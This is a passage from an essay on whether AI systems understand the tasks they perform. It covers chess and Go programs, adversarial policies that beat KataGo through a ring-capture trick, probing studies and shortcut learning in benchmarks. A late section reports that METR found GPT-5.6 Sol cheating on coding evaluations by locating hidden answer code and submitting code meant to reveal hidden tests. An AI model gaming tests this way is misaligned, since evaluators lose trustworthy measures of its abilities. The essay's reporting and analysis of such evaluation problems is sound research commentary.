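Searle's complaint that Kasparov had really played against engineers fits AlphaZero less well than Deep Blue. DeepMind's engineers wrote the learning procedure but did not supply the chess knowledge it produced. AlphaZero learnt to play well from the rules alone, like the imagined machine that discovers the formula for Nim, but unlike that machine, it cannot explain its moves and has to train again when the rules change.

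### Strong chess without search

A sceptic can still attribute AlphaZero's strength to search, since it examines far more positions than a person does. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play without search. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on positions that the search program Stockfish had scored. The network judges the available moves without calculating the moves that could follow. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), it has 270 million adjustable numbers and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess.

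A network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, also plays at this level without searching ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the network won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

These networks are much too small to be tables of chess positions, so they must use patterns that carry over to new positions. This is understanding in the third sense, at least for ordinary positions. But Ruoss's network still depends on search, because training compressed the results of Stockfish's earlier searches into it. A grandmaster's intuition also comes partly from years of calculation, but grandmasters do much of it themselves.

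Some of what a network learns is hard to get from search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can never break down. A search program may keep rating the position as winning, because no single line of play proves that every attempt will fail. The network found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

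The strongest program, Stockfish, is nevertheless closer in design to Deep Blue. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes it as relying on alpha–beta pruning, with a neural network to help it score positions. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 on one list of chess programs, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. With that gap, it would be expected to score about 77% of the points in a long match between them. Ranking programs by how well they understand chess would not necessarily give the same order as ranking them by results.

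### How a weak player beats KataGo

The best evidence that a program can win without understanding the game well comes from Go. KataGo, which learns much as AlphaZero does, is the strongest Go program anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

Their first attack led KataGo to pass too early, so that it lost under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. It also depended on a scoring convention, so it provides little evidence about how well KataGo understood the game.

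A player in Go captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the second, more revealing attack, the attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the attacker captures the ring. A human player would normally see the danger much earlier.

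Apart from this trick, the attacker plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Yet it won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

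The attackers had advantages that a critic could call unfair. They could run KataGo as often as they liked, and they used 14% as much computing power as its training had taken. KataGo also could not learn from its defeats, whereas a person who lost a large group this way would be more careful next time. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learnt the method from records of the games and, without using a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

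### Attempts to defend it

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with threatened rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two further defences. For the first, they alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, in case the older design caused the weakness.

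| Program under attack | Type of attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, after practice with rings | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
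| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same newly trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced but failed against some new variation. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and would then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions blocks the recapture. More search helps, as the two results for the newly trained ring show, but it does not make the program safe.

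KataGo's developer suggested that the older type of network evaluates groups piece by piece and so fails on large rings. The transformer result counts against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may seldom produce the positions it evaluates wrongly. These results date from 2024, and later versions may defend better.

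One weakness need not mean that KataGo understands nothing about Go, just as someone who falls for an optical illusion can still see. But people can usually correct a mistake like KataGo's once they know about it. Tseng and colleagues point out that even a novice can easily learn to defend against a ring. KataGo practised against many rings and still lost to slightly different ones, so what it had learnt did not carry over the way a general idea of a threatened group would.

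The result also bears on whether KataGo grasps meaning, if meaning is a matter of role. To a Go player, a group is "alive" if the opponent cannot capture it, whatever its shape. KataGo's estimates fit this idea in normal games but not when the group forms a ring. The defeats don't show whether KataGo is conscious, since a conscious player could make the same mistake.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

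Block argued that we should look at how a system produces its answers. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this by searching AlphaZero's network for ideas that chess players use. They used probes, simple formulas meant to predict one fact about a position from the network's internal numbers.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers. A probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict a feature of the position, such as whether a player is under threat. The researchers set the weights using up to 100,000 positions and tested the probe on others. They scored it by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. If the probe can predict the feature, the layer contains that information in an easily accessible form.

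Probing needs a control because the position itself already contains every fact about threats. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained other probes directly on the network's input, and trained others to predict random numbers. Many concepts were much easier to predict from the inner layers than from the input, so the network had partly computed them. A probe trained to predict the overall score given by an older version of Stockfish reached an r² above 0.75. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, which suggests that the network computes consequences at least one move ahead without any search.

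The probe's largest mistakes support the same conclusion. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe predicted too high a score for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately. AlphaZero's network apparently already accounted for them.

AlphaZero trained without any human games, so it could not have copied these concepts from people. It began using the number and value of the pieces early in training, and the safety of the king only later. Learning such concepts is better evidence of understanding than a win, because a list of memorised moves would contain no reusable measure of king safety.

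But a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information it finds. The probe may detect something that tends to accompany a threat rather than the threat itself, or information that plays no part in choosing the move. McGrath and colleagues stress that their method reveals correlations, not causes. They could alter the network's numbers and see whether its moves changed, but this might put the network into a state that never occurs in play. Some human concepts, especially ones about pawns, also proved hard or impossible to find.

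### Teaching the program's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They compared positions that AlphaZero's search preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. They discarded any concept that also appeared in the network's response to human games. They kept the rest only if another network could learn them from examples and then choose better moves.

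Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting was, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters matched its choices more often in new positions. Only four players took part, and practice at this type of puzzle could account for part of the improvement.

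Berliner and Day had failed to get any such ideas from Thompson's endgame table. AlphaZero's moves, by contrast, evidently follow patterns that a strong player can learn and apply. This is evidence that AlphaZero understands chess in the third sense. But AlphaZero provided very good examples without explaining them, and the grandmasters worked out for themselves what the examples had in common. Someone who denies that programs can be conscious could accept all of this and the probing results too.

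### Does a model that predicts moves keep track of the board?

AlphaZero receives the full board at every turn. A model that receives only a list of moves must work out the position itself, unless it can choose moves without doing so. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues investigated this with Othello-GPT, a small language model that learnt to predict legal moves from written records of Othello games. Its training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board, yet probes could still read from its internal numbers which discs were on which squares.

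The researchers then changed those numbers so that the probes would show a different position. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in the new position, so the model was using the board that the probes had found to choose its moves. If meaning comes from a symbol's role among other symbols, this is good evidence that a model can grasp what the names of moves refer to within the game. However, a 2024 analysis argued that the model had learnt a loose collection of rules of thumb rather than one consistent procedure.

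Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can make accurate predictions despite serious gaps in what it has learnt. In Connect Four, for example, a column stays open until it is full, so a program that ignores the board and names columns at random will usually make a legal move. Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter checks. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the lists lead to different positions, the model should recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them. Models trained on taxi routes in New York nearly always gave valid directions but did badly on these checks. A map reconstructed from their predictions contained streets that do not exist, and the models made mistakes when they met unexpected detours.

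Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, applied a harsher test to chess models. They trained 24 models on lists of moves. Those trained on the most data predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. An opponent program then played against each model, always choosing the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

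Every model made illegal moves. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games, and another trained on 16 million human games did so in just under 40%. When each game began with 60 random legal moves, the second model's rate rose to 86%, so its earlier result had depended on the games resembling those that people play.

Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to read the board from the models' last layer. When the models trained on the most data made an illegal move, that move was usually also illegal in the position the probe read. The last layer therefore contained the information needed to rule out the move, but the model apparently did not use it. This conflicts with the Othello result only in part, since a model might use the board in an earlier layer, which they did not probe.

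The test is hard for people too, because playing from a list of moves is like playing blindfold chess. Most players would soon lose track of a random position, but they could then set up a board and replay the moves. Illegal moves are stronger evidence against understanding if the model still makes them when shown the position.

### Language models at chess

Specialised chess programs cannot discuss their moves. General language models can explain what a fortress is or why a king needs protection, but in 2025 they played far worse than the specialised programs. *ChessArena* (2025) ranked several of them below Maia-1100, a small network that imitates modest human players. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words as of April 2026. It named OpenAI's o3, the winner of a 2025 exhibition tournament between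 language models, as the best reasoning model at chess. Newer models may have changed this.

Language models also have trouble keeping track of the board. *ChessQA* (2025) describes tests in which they must work out a position from a list of moves, and they make mistakes when the games are long. An explanation of a move is poor evidence of understanding if the model has put a piece on the wrong square.

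The share of legal moves a model produces can understate or overstate how well it knows the rules of chess. In one setting of *ChessArena*, only 47% of o3's answers counted as legal moves, but 51% were in the wrong format and fewer than 2% were illegal moves. A small model given extra chess training produced legal moves 99.6% of the time when the prompt listed them, but only 69% of the time without the list, so the higher figure mostly shows that it could choose from a list.

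*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which models had to estimate which side was winning in a chess position that can never occur in a legal game, with a white pawn on White's first rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and correctly explained why. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat gave scores, and DeepSeek Chat rated White as certain to win. A model that gave a score may still know the rules, because the prompt told the models to estimate scores as a chess engine would, and Stockfish also returned a score for the position.

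## How do systems pass tests of understanding by shortcuts?

A chess model can choose legal moves from a list without knowing the rules well. Psychologists met the same problem with a horse called Clever Hans. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. He seemed able to do sums, read, tell the time and recognise musical notes. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of Berlin's zoo, concluded that nobody was using a trick. Hans could also answer questions from other people, so ordinary fraud seemed unlikely.

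### How Pfungst found the cue

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained how the horse Hans answered questions. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. To test addition, the horse's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem with both men knowing the answer.

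| Test | Correct with possible help | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number, when the questioner did or did not know it | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers, when the questioners did or did not know the sum | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a number, when Hans could or could not see the questioner | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

The questioners helped Hans through tiny movements they did not know they were making. After asking a question, they bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

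If the questioner's head moved a moment late, the horse Hans had already begun another tap, so he drew his hoof back before it reached the ground. Spectators took even this as a sign of thinking, believing that he had nearly made an error and then remembered the right answer.

Earlier tests had failed to reveal the cue because they were poorly controlled. When Hans wore small blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted these as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it look as if Hans did not need to. Von Osten also believed that Hans could hear questions people only thought. His own experiments seemed to prove it, because Hans nearly always answered wrongly when the sound was blocked. Pfungst could not reproduce this result and attributed it to autosuggestion. Von Osten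 expected Hans to fail and presumably moved in a way that caused the failure.

A tester who suspects a shortcut can copy Pfungst's method by working out what else could be supplying the answer, removing it, and seeing whether performance collapses. Better still, the tester can make that cue point to a wrong answer, as Pfungst did with 3 and 4.

### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Neural networks learn in a way that makes shortcuts likely. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore get every training picture right by using shape, size or position. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the feature people cared about, and the network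 used position.

Researchers usually divide a collection of data at random, train a system on one part and test it on the other. This shows whether the system has only memorised its examples. But an accidental pattern in the collection will appear in both parts, so a system that relies on the pattern will pass. The network did well on new pictures with the stars and moons in their usual places, but it did no better than guessing when Geirhos and colleagues moved them.

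A program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays also relied on a shortcut. It worked well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learnt to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily remove such patterns. Most photographs of cows show grass because cows usually stand on grass, so a network that relies on grass to identify cows will do well on most photographs but fail when the cow is on a beach.

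### Three reading tests

Researchers found similar shortcuts in tests of whether language models could read. The models in three studies from 2018 and 2019 are now outdated, but each study used a method that still works.

In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues examined a task called natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The dogs are asleep". The researchers removed the first sentence of each pair and trained a simple program on the second sentence alone. Nobody can do the task properly without the first sentence, but the program still got about 67% right on one large benchmark and 53% on another. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

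The cue came from the people who wrote the sentences. When asked for a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote about someone sleeping. When asked for something that followed, they often replaced a specific word with a general one such as "animal". Gururangan and colleagues kept only the questions that their program had got wrong. The best of three full models scored roughly 86% on the whole test and 73% on these questions. So the models had done some of the task without the shortcut, though less than their overall scores suggested.

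In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test for one shortcut, the rule that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. "The senator thanked the nurse" contains every word of "The nurse thanked the senator", but neither implies the other. In the benchmark the researchers studied, 2,158 training examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it. Their test, HANS, had 30,000 examples, and the rule gave the wrong answer for half of them. BERT, then a leading language model, scored about 84% on the ordinary benchmark. On HANS it was nearly always right when the rule gave the correct answer, but right less than a fifth of the time when the rule gave the wrong one.

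McCoy and two colleagues later trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, varying only the order of the examples and some random starting numbers. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary benchmark, but on pairs like the one about the senator and the nurse, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies had learned different rules that worked about equally well on the benchmark, just as shape and position both worked for telling stars from moons.

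Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, also in 2019, looked at a task about arguments. In one item, the argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The model must choose the assumption that makes this argument work, either that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do. BERT's best result was 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. But the word "not" was a useful clue to the right assumption, and BERT could reach 71% when it was given only the two assumptions.

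Niven and Kao removed the advantage by adding a reversed copy of every item. If the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the two assumptions stay the same but the other one is now correct. Every clue in the wording of the assumptions therefore points to the right answer exactly half the time. BERT's best result fell to 53%, even after training on the balanced items. The training set was small, which might also explain why a system failed to learn the task. But the original 77% was poor evidence that BERT could follow an argument.

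Later models did better on HANS. Lifu Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that larger pretrained models improved because they learnt from the few training examples that broke the word-matching rule. In 2022 Chenglei Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 a handful of examples instead of training it on the whole benchmark. It scored about 78% on the ordinary questions and only slightly lower, 75%, on HANS, where the shortcut fails. High scores from the newest models would be harder to interpret, because they may have trained on the questions and answers, which have been public for years.

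### The rise and fall of the Winograd schema

Levesque, whose book of sums showed how large an answer table would have to be, proposed a test in 2011 that he hoped would resist shortcuts from the start. He developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern and named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an example in 1972. Here is one pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
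- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The question is what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People answer at once because they know that a large thing won't fit into a small one.

Changing one word reverses the answer, so a rule such as "choose the first noun" will get exactly one sentence of each pair right. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a simpler clue would solve. They rejected one about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since a program needs to know only that pills cannot be pregnant. They rejected another in which a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "fast" is associated with racing cars. A good pair should not be answerable by counting how often words appear together.

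For a few years, programs did poorly on the test. At a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58%, short of the 90% needed to qualify for a $25,000 prize. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google replaced the pronoun with each possible noun and chose the sentence that a language model rated more probable. This method got about 64% right. A year later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 similar problems, called WinoGrande, and used software to filter out those with obvious clues. A model trained on these problems scored 90% on the original questions.

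Some questions contained the kind of clue that the designers wanted to exclude. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya gives the example of a tree that falls on a roof, and someone has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. In an earlier study, Paul Trichelair and colleagues counted 37 such questions out of 273, or 13.5%, too few to explain a score of 90%.

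In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for less obvious clues. They gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%. They also removed the part of the sentence that settles the question and checked whether models could still answer. Under the stricter scoring, popular models without special training did no better than chance. They concluded that most of the progress came from training on thousands of similar problems, and doubted that such training could supply common sense in general.

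Vid Kocijan and four colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, reviewed the whole history of the challenge in a paper that announced its defeat. They accepted that language models had beaten it but not that the models had common sense. They thought the test was weaker than its designers had believed, because a system could work out what pronouns referred to without having the other abilities that people use for the same task.

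I agree with most of this, but "roofs need repairing and trees don't" is common sense, and people use it too. Learning it from text is a shortcut only if the model goes wrong when the usual association fails, for instance in a story about someone who mends artificial trees. Later models also kept improving. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, the larger set, after seeing five examples. That score is hard to explain by a few loose associations, though WinoGrande tests only one kind of question.

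### Passing for a person

Shortcuts can also work in conversation, even though a judge can ask anything instead of keeping to a fixed set of questions. A programmer can give a program a character that makes its weaknesses look normal. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT showed this in the 1960s with ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and turned the user's own sentences into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything while appearing to know nothing about it.

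*Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) describes how people responded to ELIZA almost thirty years later. The organisers of the first Loebner contest, held in Boston in 1991, let people applying to be judges chat with it on a laptop with no cable connecting it to anything. More than half thought they were talking to a person.

In the contest, ten judges each spent fourteen minutes with every candidate, six programs and two people. Each candidate had a single topic because nobody expected a program to pass as human in a free conversation. Cynthia Clay, one of the two people, talked about Shakespeare. The judges rated her the most human candidate, but two of them took her for a computer, probably because she seemed to know more than a person could. The winning program had "whimsical conversation" as its chosen topic and fooled five of the ten judges. Shieber, who defended Turing's test against the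 lookup-table argument, pointed out that on such a topic a nonsensical reply can pass for a joke.

The program Eugene Goostman was presented as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa, so judges could attribute its poor English and gaps in knowledge to age and nationality. In June 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London, ten of thirty judges took it for a person after five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. They relied on Turing's prediction that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, though Turing had not offered this as a pass mark.

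Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better trial in 2025. Each of 284 participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. A machine as convincing as a person would pass as the person half the time. The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

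| Machine | Judges who chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed by the usual standard, but the persona doubled its success, and a page of instructions about slang cannot have doubled how much it understood. So the trial measured manner as well as ability. GPT-4.5 also did better than the real people it competed against, so the judges must have been looking for signs of humanity that the people did not always show.

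ELIZA is the control suggested earlier, a system that nearly everyone agrees understands nothing. Judges chose it as the human about as often as they chose GPT-4o. In an earlier trial, Jones and Bergen found that some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern language model and so must be an uncooperative person. When the machine was ELIZA, the real person was 77 ÷ 23, or about 3.3, times as likely as ELIZA to be judged human. When it was GPT-4.5 with its persona, the figure was 27 ÷ 73, or about 0.4, so whichever one was judged human was more likely to be the machine.

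GPT-4.5 needed skill to get this result. It had to follow what the judge said and play a consistent character, which ELIZA cannot do. But five minutes of chat, much of it small talk, mainly show that people cannot rely on their first impressions.

### The gaming problem

Goostman's programmers chose its excuses one by one, whereas a language model learns how people present themselves from an enormous amount of their writing. In a 2023 essay for Aeon, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described how this creates what they called the gaming problem for tests of sentience, the capacity to have feelings, which is closest to the conscious sense of understanding. Researchers look for sentience in animals using lists of outward signs. A model that has read countless descriptions of pain, fear and pleasure can reproduce such signs whether or not it feels anything, and it need not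 intend to deceive anyone.

Hermit crabs that receive a small electric shock inside their shells are more likely to leave shells of a kind they like less. They appear to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, which is some evidence that the shock feels bad. Nobody taught the crabs what a creature in pain would do. If a chatbot says that it would put up with some pain for a good enough reward, its training text could explain the answer, because people often write about such choices.

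The likelihood ratio of a sign depends on how the system acquired it. A sign that is good evidence in a crab may have a ratio close to 1 in a language model. Similarly, when Hans drew back his hoof, spectators interpreted the movement as they would interpret hesitation in a person.

Training on human text does not rule out that a language model has feelings, since children also learn from other people how to talk about theirs. But children cry before they can speak, and we have no comparable evidence from a language model before it is trained on that text. Andrews and Birch therefore recommend looking for signs that a system could not have learned by imitation, which probably means examining how it works inside. Imitation is less of a problem for the third sense of understanding, ability that carries over to new cases. A model can imitate the way a mathematician talks, but if it keeps solving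 problems that nobody has solved before, imitation does not explain its success.

### Potemkin understanding

School exams raise a related problem, because they test people on only a small sample of questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried to state exactly when this is justified. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. A haiku, for example, is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will define the haiku wrongly and write every haiku with the same mistake. People misunderstand concepts in only a few such ways, so a few questions can reveal whether someone has misunderstood.

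Let f\* be the correct rule and let F be the set of rules that people actually hold, including the mistaken ones. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S with this property:

if a rule f in F agrees with f\* on every question in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all of S correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model may use a rule that is not in F. If it answers all of S correctly using the wrong rule, Mancoridis and colleagues call its understanding "potemkin", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

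"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams written for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people do. This condition is slightly too strong, because an exam might still detect a misunderstanding that no person would have. The exam is valid if a model can't pass it while misunderstanding the material in any way, human or not.

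To find out, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined, produce their own, and edit examples to make them fit or not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme.

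The published failure rates were 55% for recognising examples, 40% for producing them and 40% for editing them. The models got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate because guessing would get half the questions right and they wanted 100% to mean pure guesswork. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post also halves the other two figures, to 20%, but according to the paper's note on the results, only the recognition figures had been doubled.

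The post's more serious complaint is that no people took the test. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so the gap between defining and using a concept may not be unique to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues answer a similar worry with examples of failures that no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried crediting a model with a concept only after it had both defined it and used it correctly several times, but its later answers improved only modestly. Both points help, but neither shows how often people would fail. The critic guesses that they would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time, which seems likely.

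A second experiment checked models against themselves, so it needed no human comparison. Each model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later judged which it was. On average the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, in fewer than 2%. In a third experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded their own answers. One model, after correctly identifying second cousins, wrote a question about two people whose grandparents included a pair of cousins. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong.

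Such a mark counts as misunderstanding in their results, although a slip in grading would produce it too. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may contradict themselves less.

How much a failure shows depends on whether the model lacked the ability or had it but didn't use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* connects this with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what someone can do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A model that fails only because of the answer format may still give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Rhyme may be hard for a similar reason, since a model processes chunks of written text rather than sound. People in experiments often get instructions and practice questions that models may not get.

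*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that understanding comes in degrees, in people as well as machines. On that view, a critic cannot treat every failure as decisive and dismiss every success as memorisation. Mancoridis and colleagues have good evidence that we can infer less from a model's correct definition than from a student's, but weaker evidence that the models understood nothing of the concepts they defined.

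### When the shortcut is cheating

Hans could not do the sums himself, so he failed once Pfungst removed the cue. A capable model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done without one. This makes its score hard to interpret, as the research organisation METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.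 In one task the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

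Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do those tasks, when it may just have found an easier way. Counting it as success credits the model with programming it did not do. Leaving those attempts out avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably.

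The choice affects how the model compares with its rivals. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour figure put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest figure would put it far ahead of both. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not much beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

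*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) relates such problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But finding a flaw in a test can take skill. A model that works out where the answers are and how to extract them has adapted to an unfamiliar situation, which is some evidence of understanding in the third sense. However, this is evidence of skill at breaking into tests, and little evidence of whether the model could have written the program.

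To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks, as Pfungst did when he replaced the small blinders with larger ones. Clearer rules might also help, since METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

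## When is a test rigged for the machine, or against it?

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of METR's test without METR's help, but in other cases the people who set or run the test are at fault. They may choose a task they know the machine can win, give one side better conditions, let the machine see the questions beforehand, report only its best results, or mark its answers wrongly. They can do most of these things by accident, and some of them put the machine at a disadvantage.

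A tester's intentions matter for assigning blame, but they don't change the likelihood ratio. Von Osten was honest, yet his tests of Clever Hans still misled people.

### Choosing a task the machine can win

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a character called a hero. In April 2019, a system called OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. Players normally choose from 117 heroes. This match allowed only 17, and it excluded items that let a player control several units at once, because OpenAI had not trained the system to handle them.

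OG played under the same restrictions, but they had developed their skill in the full game, while OpenAI Five had spent the equivalent of 45,000 years playing the restricted version. Its win is good evidence that it could outplay champions at that version, but little evidence of how it would cope with a hero it had never met. A test of whether its ability carries over to new cases would need to measure that.

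Two earlier events suggest how much such rules can matter. In early August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games out of three against a team of strong players, under rules that gave every player an indestructible courier to fetch items. Later that month it played with the normal courier and lost both games against professionals. The professionals were also better players, so the change of courier does not fully explain the losses.

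Researchers often simplify a task to make progress, and OpenAI announced its restrictions. But the result becomes misleading when people repeat it without mentioning those restrictions.

### Unequal conditions

Kasparov complained that IBM could study his games while he had seen almost nothing of Deep Blue's. IBM's next famous contest drew a different complaint. In February 2011 its Watson system beat two of the greatest champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600.

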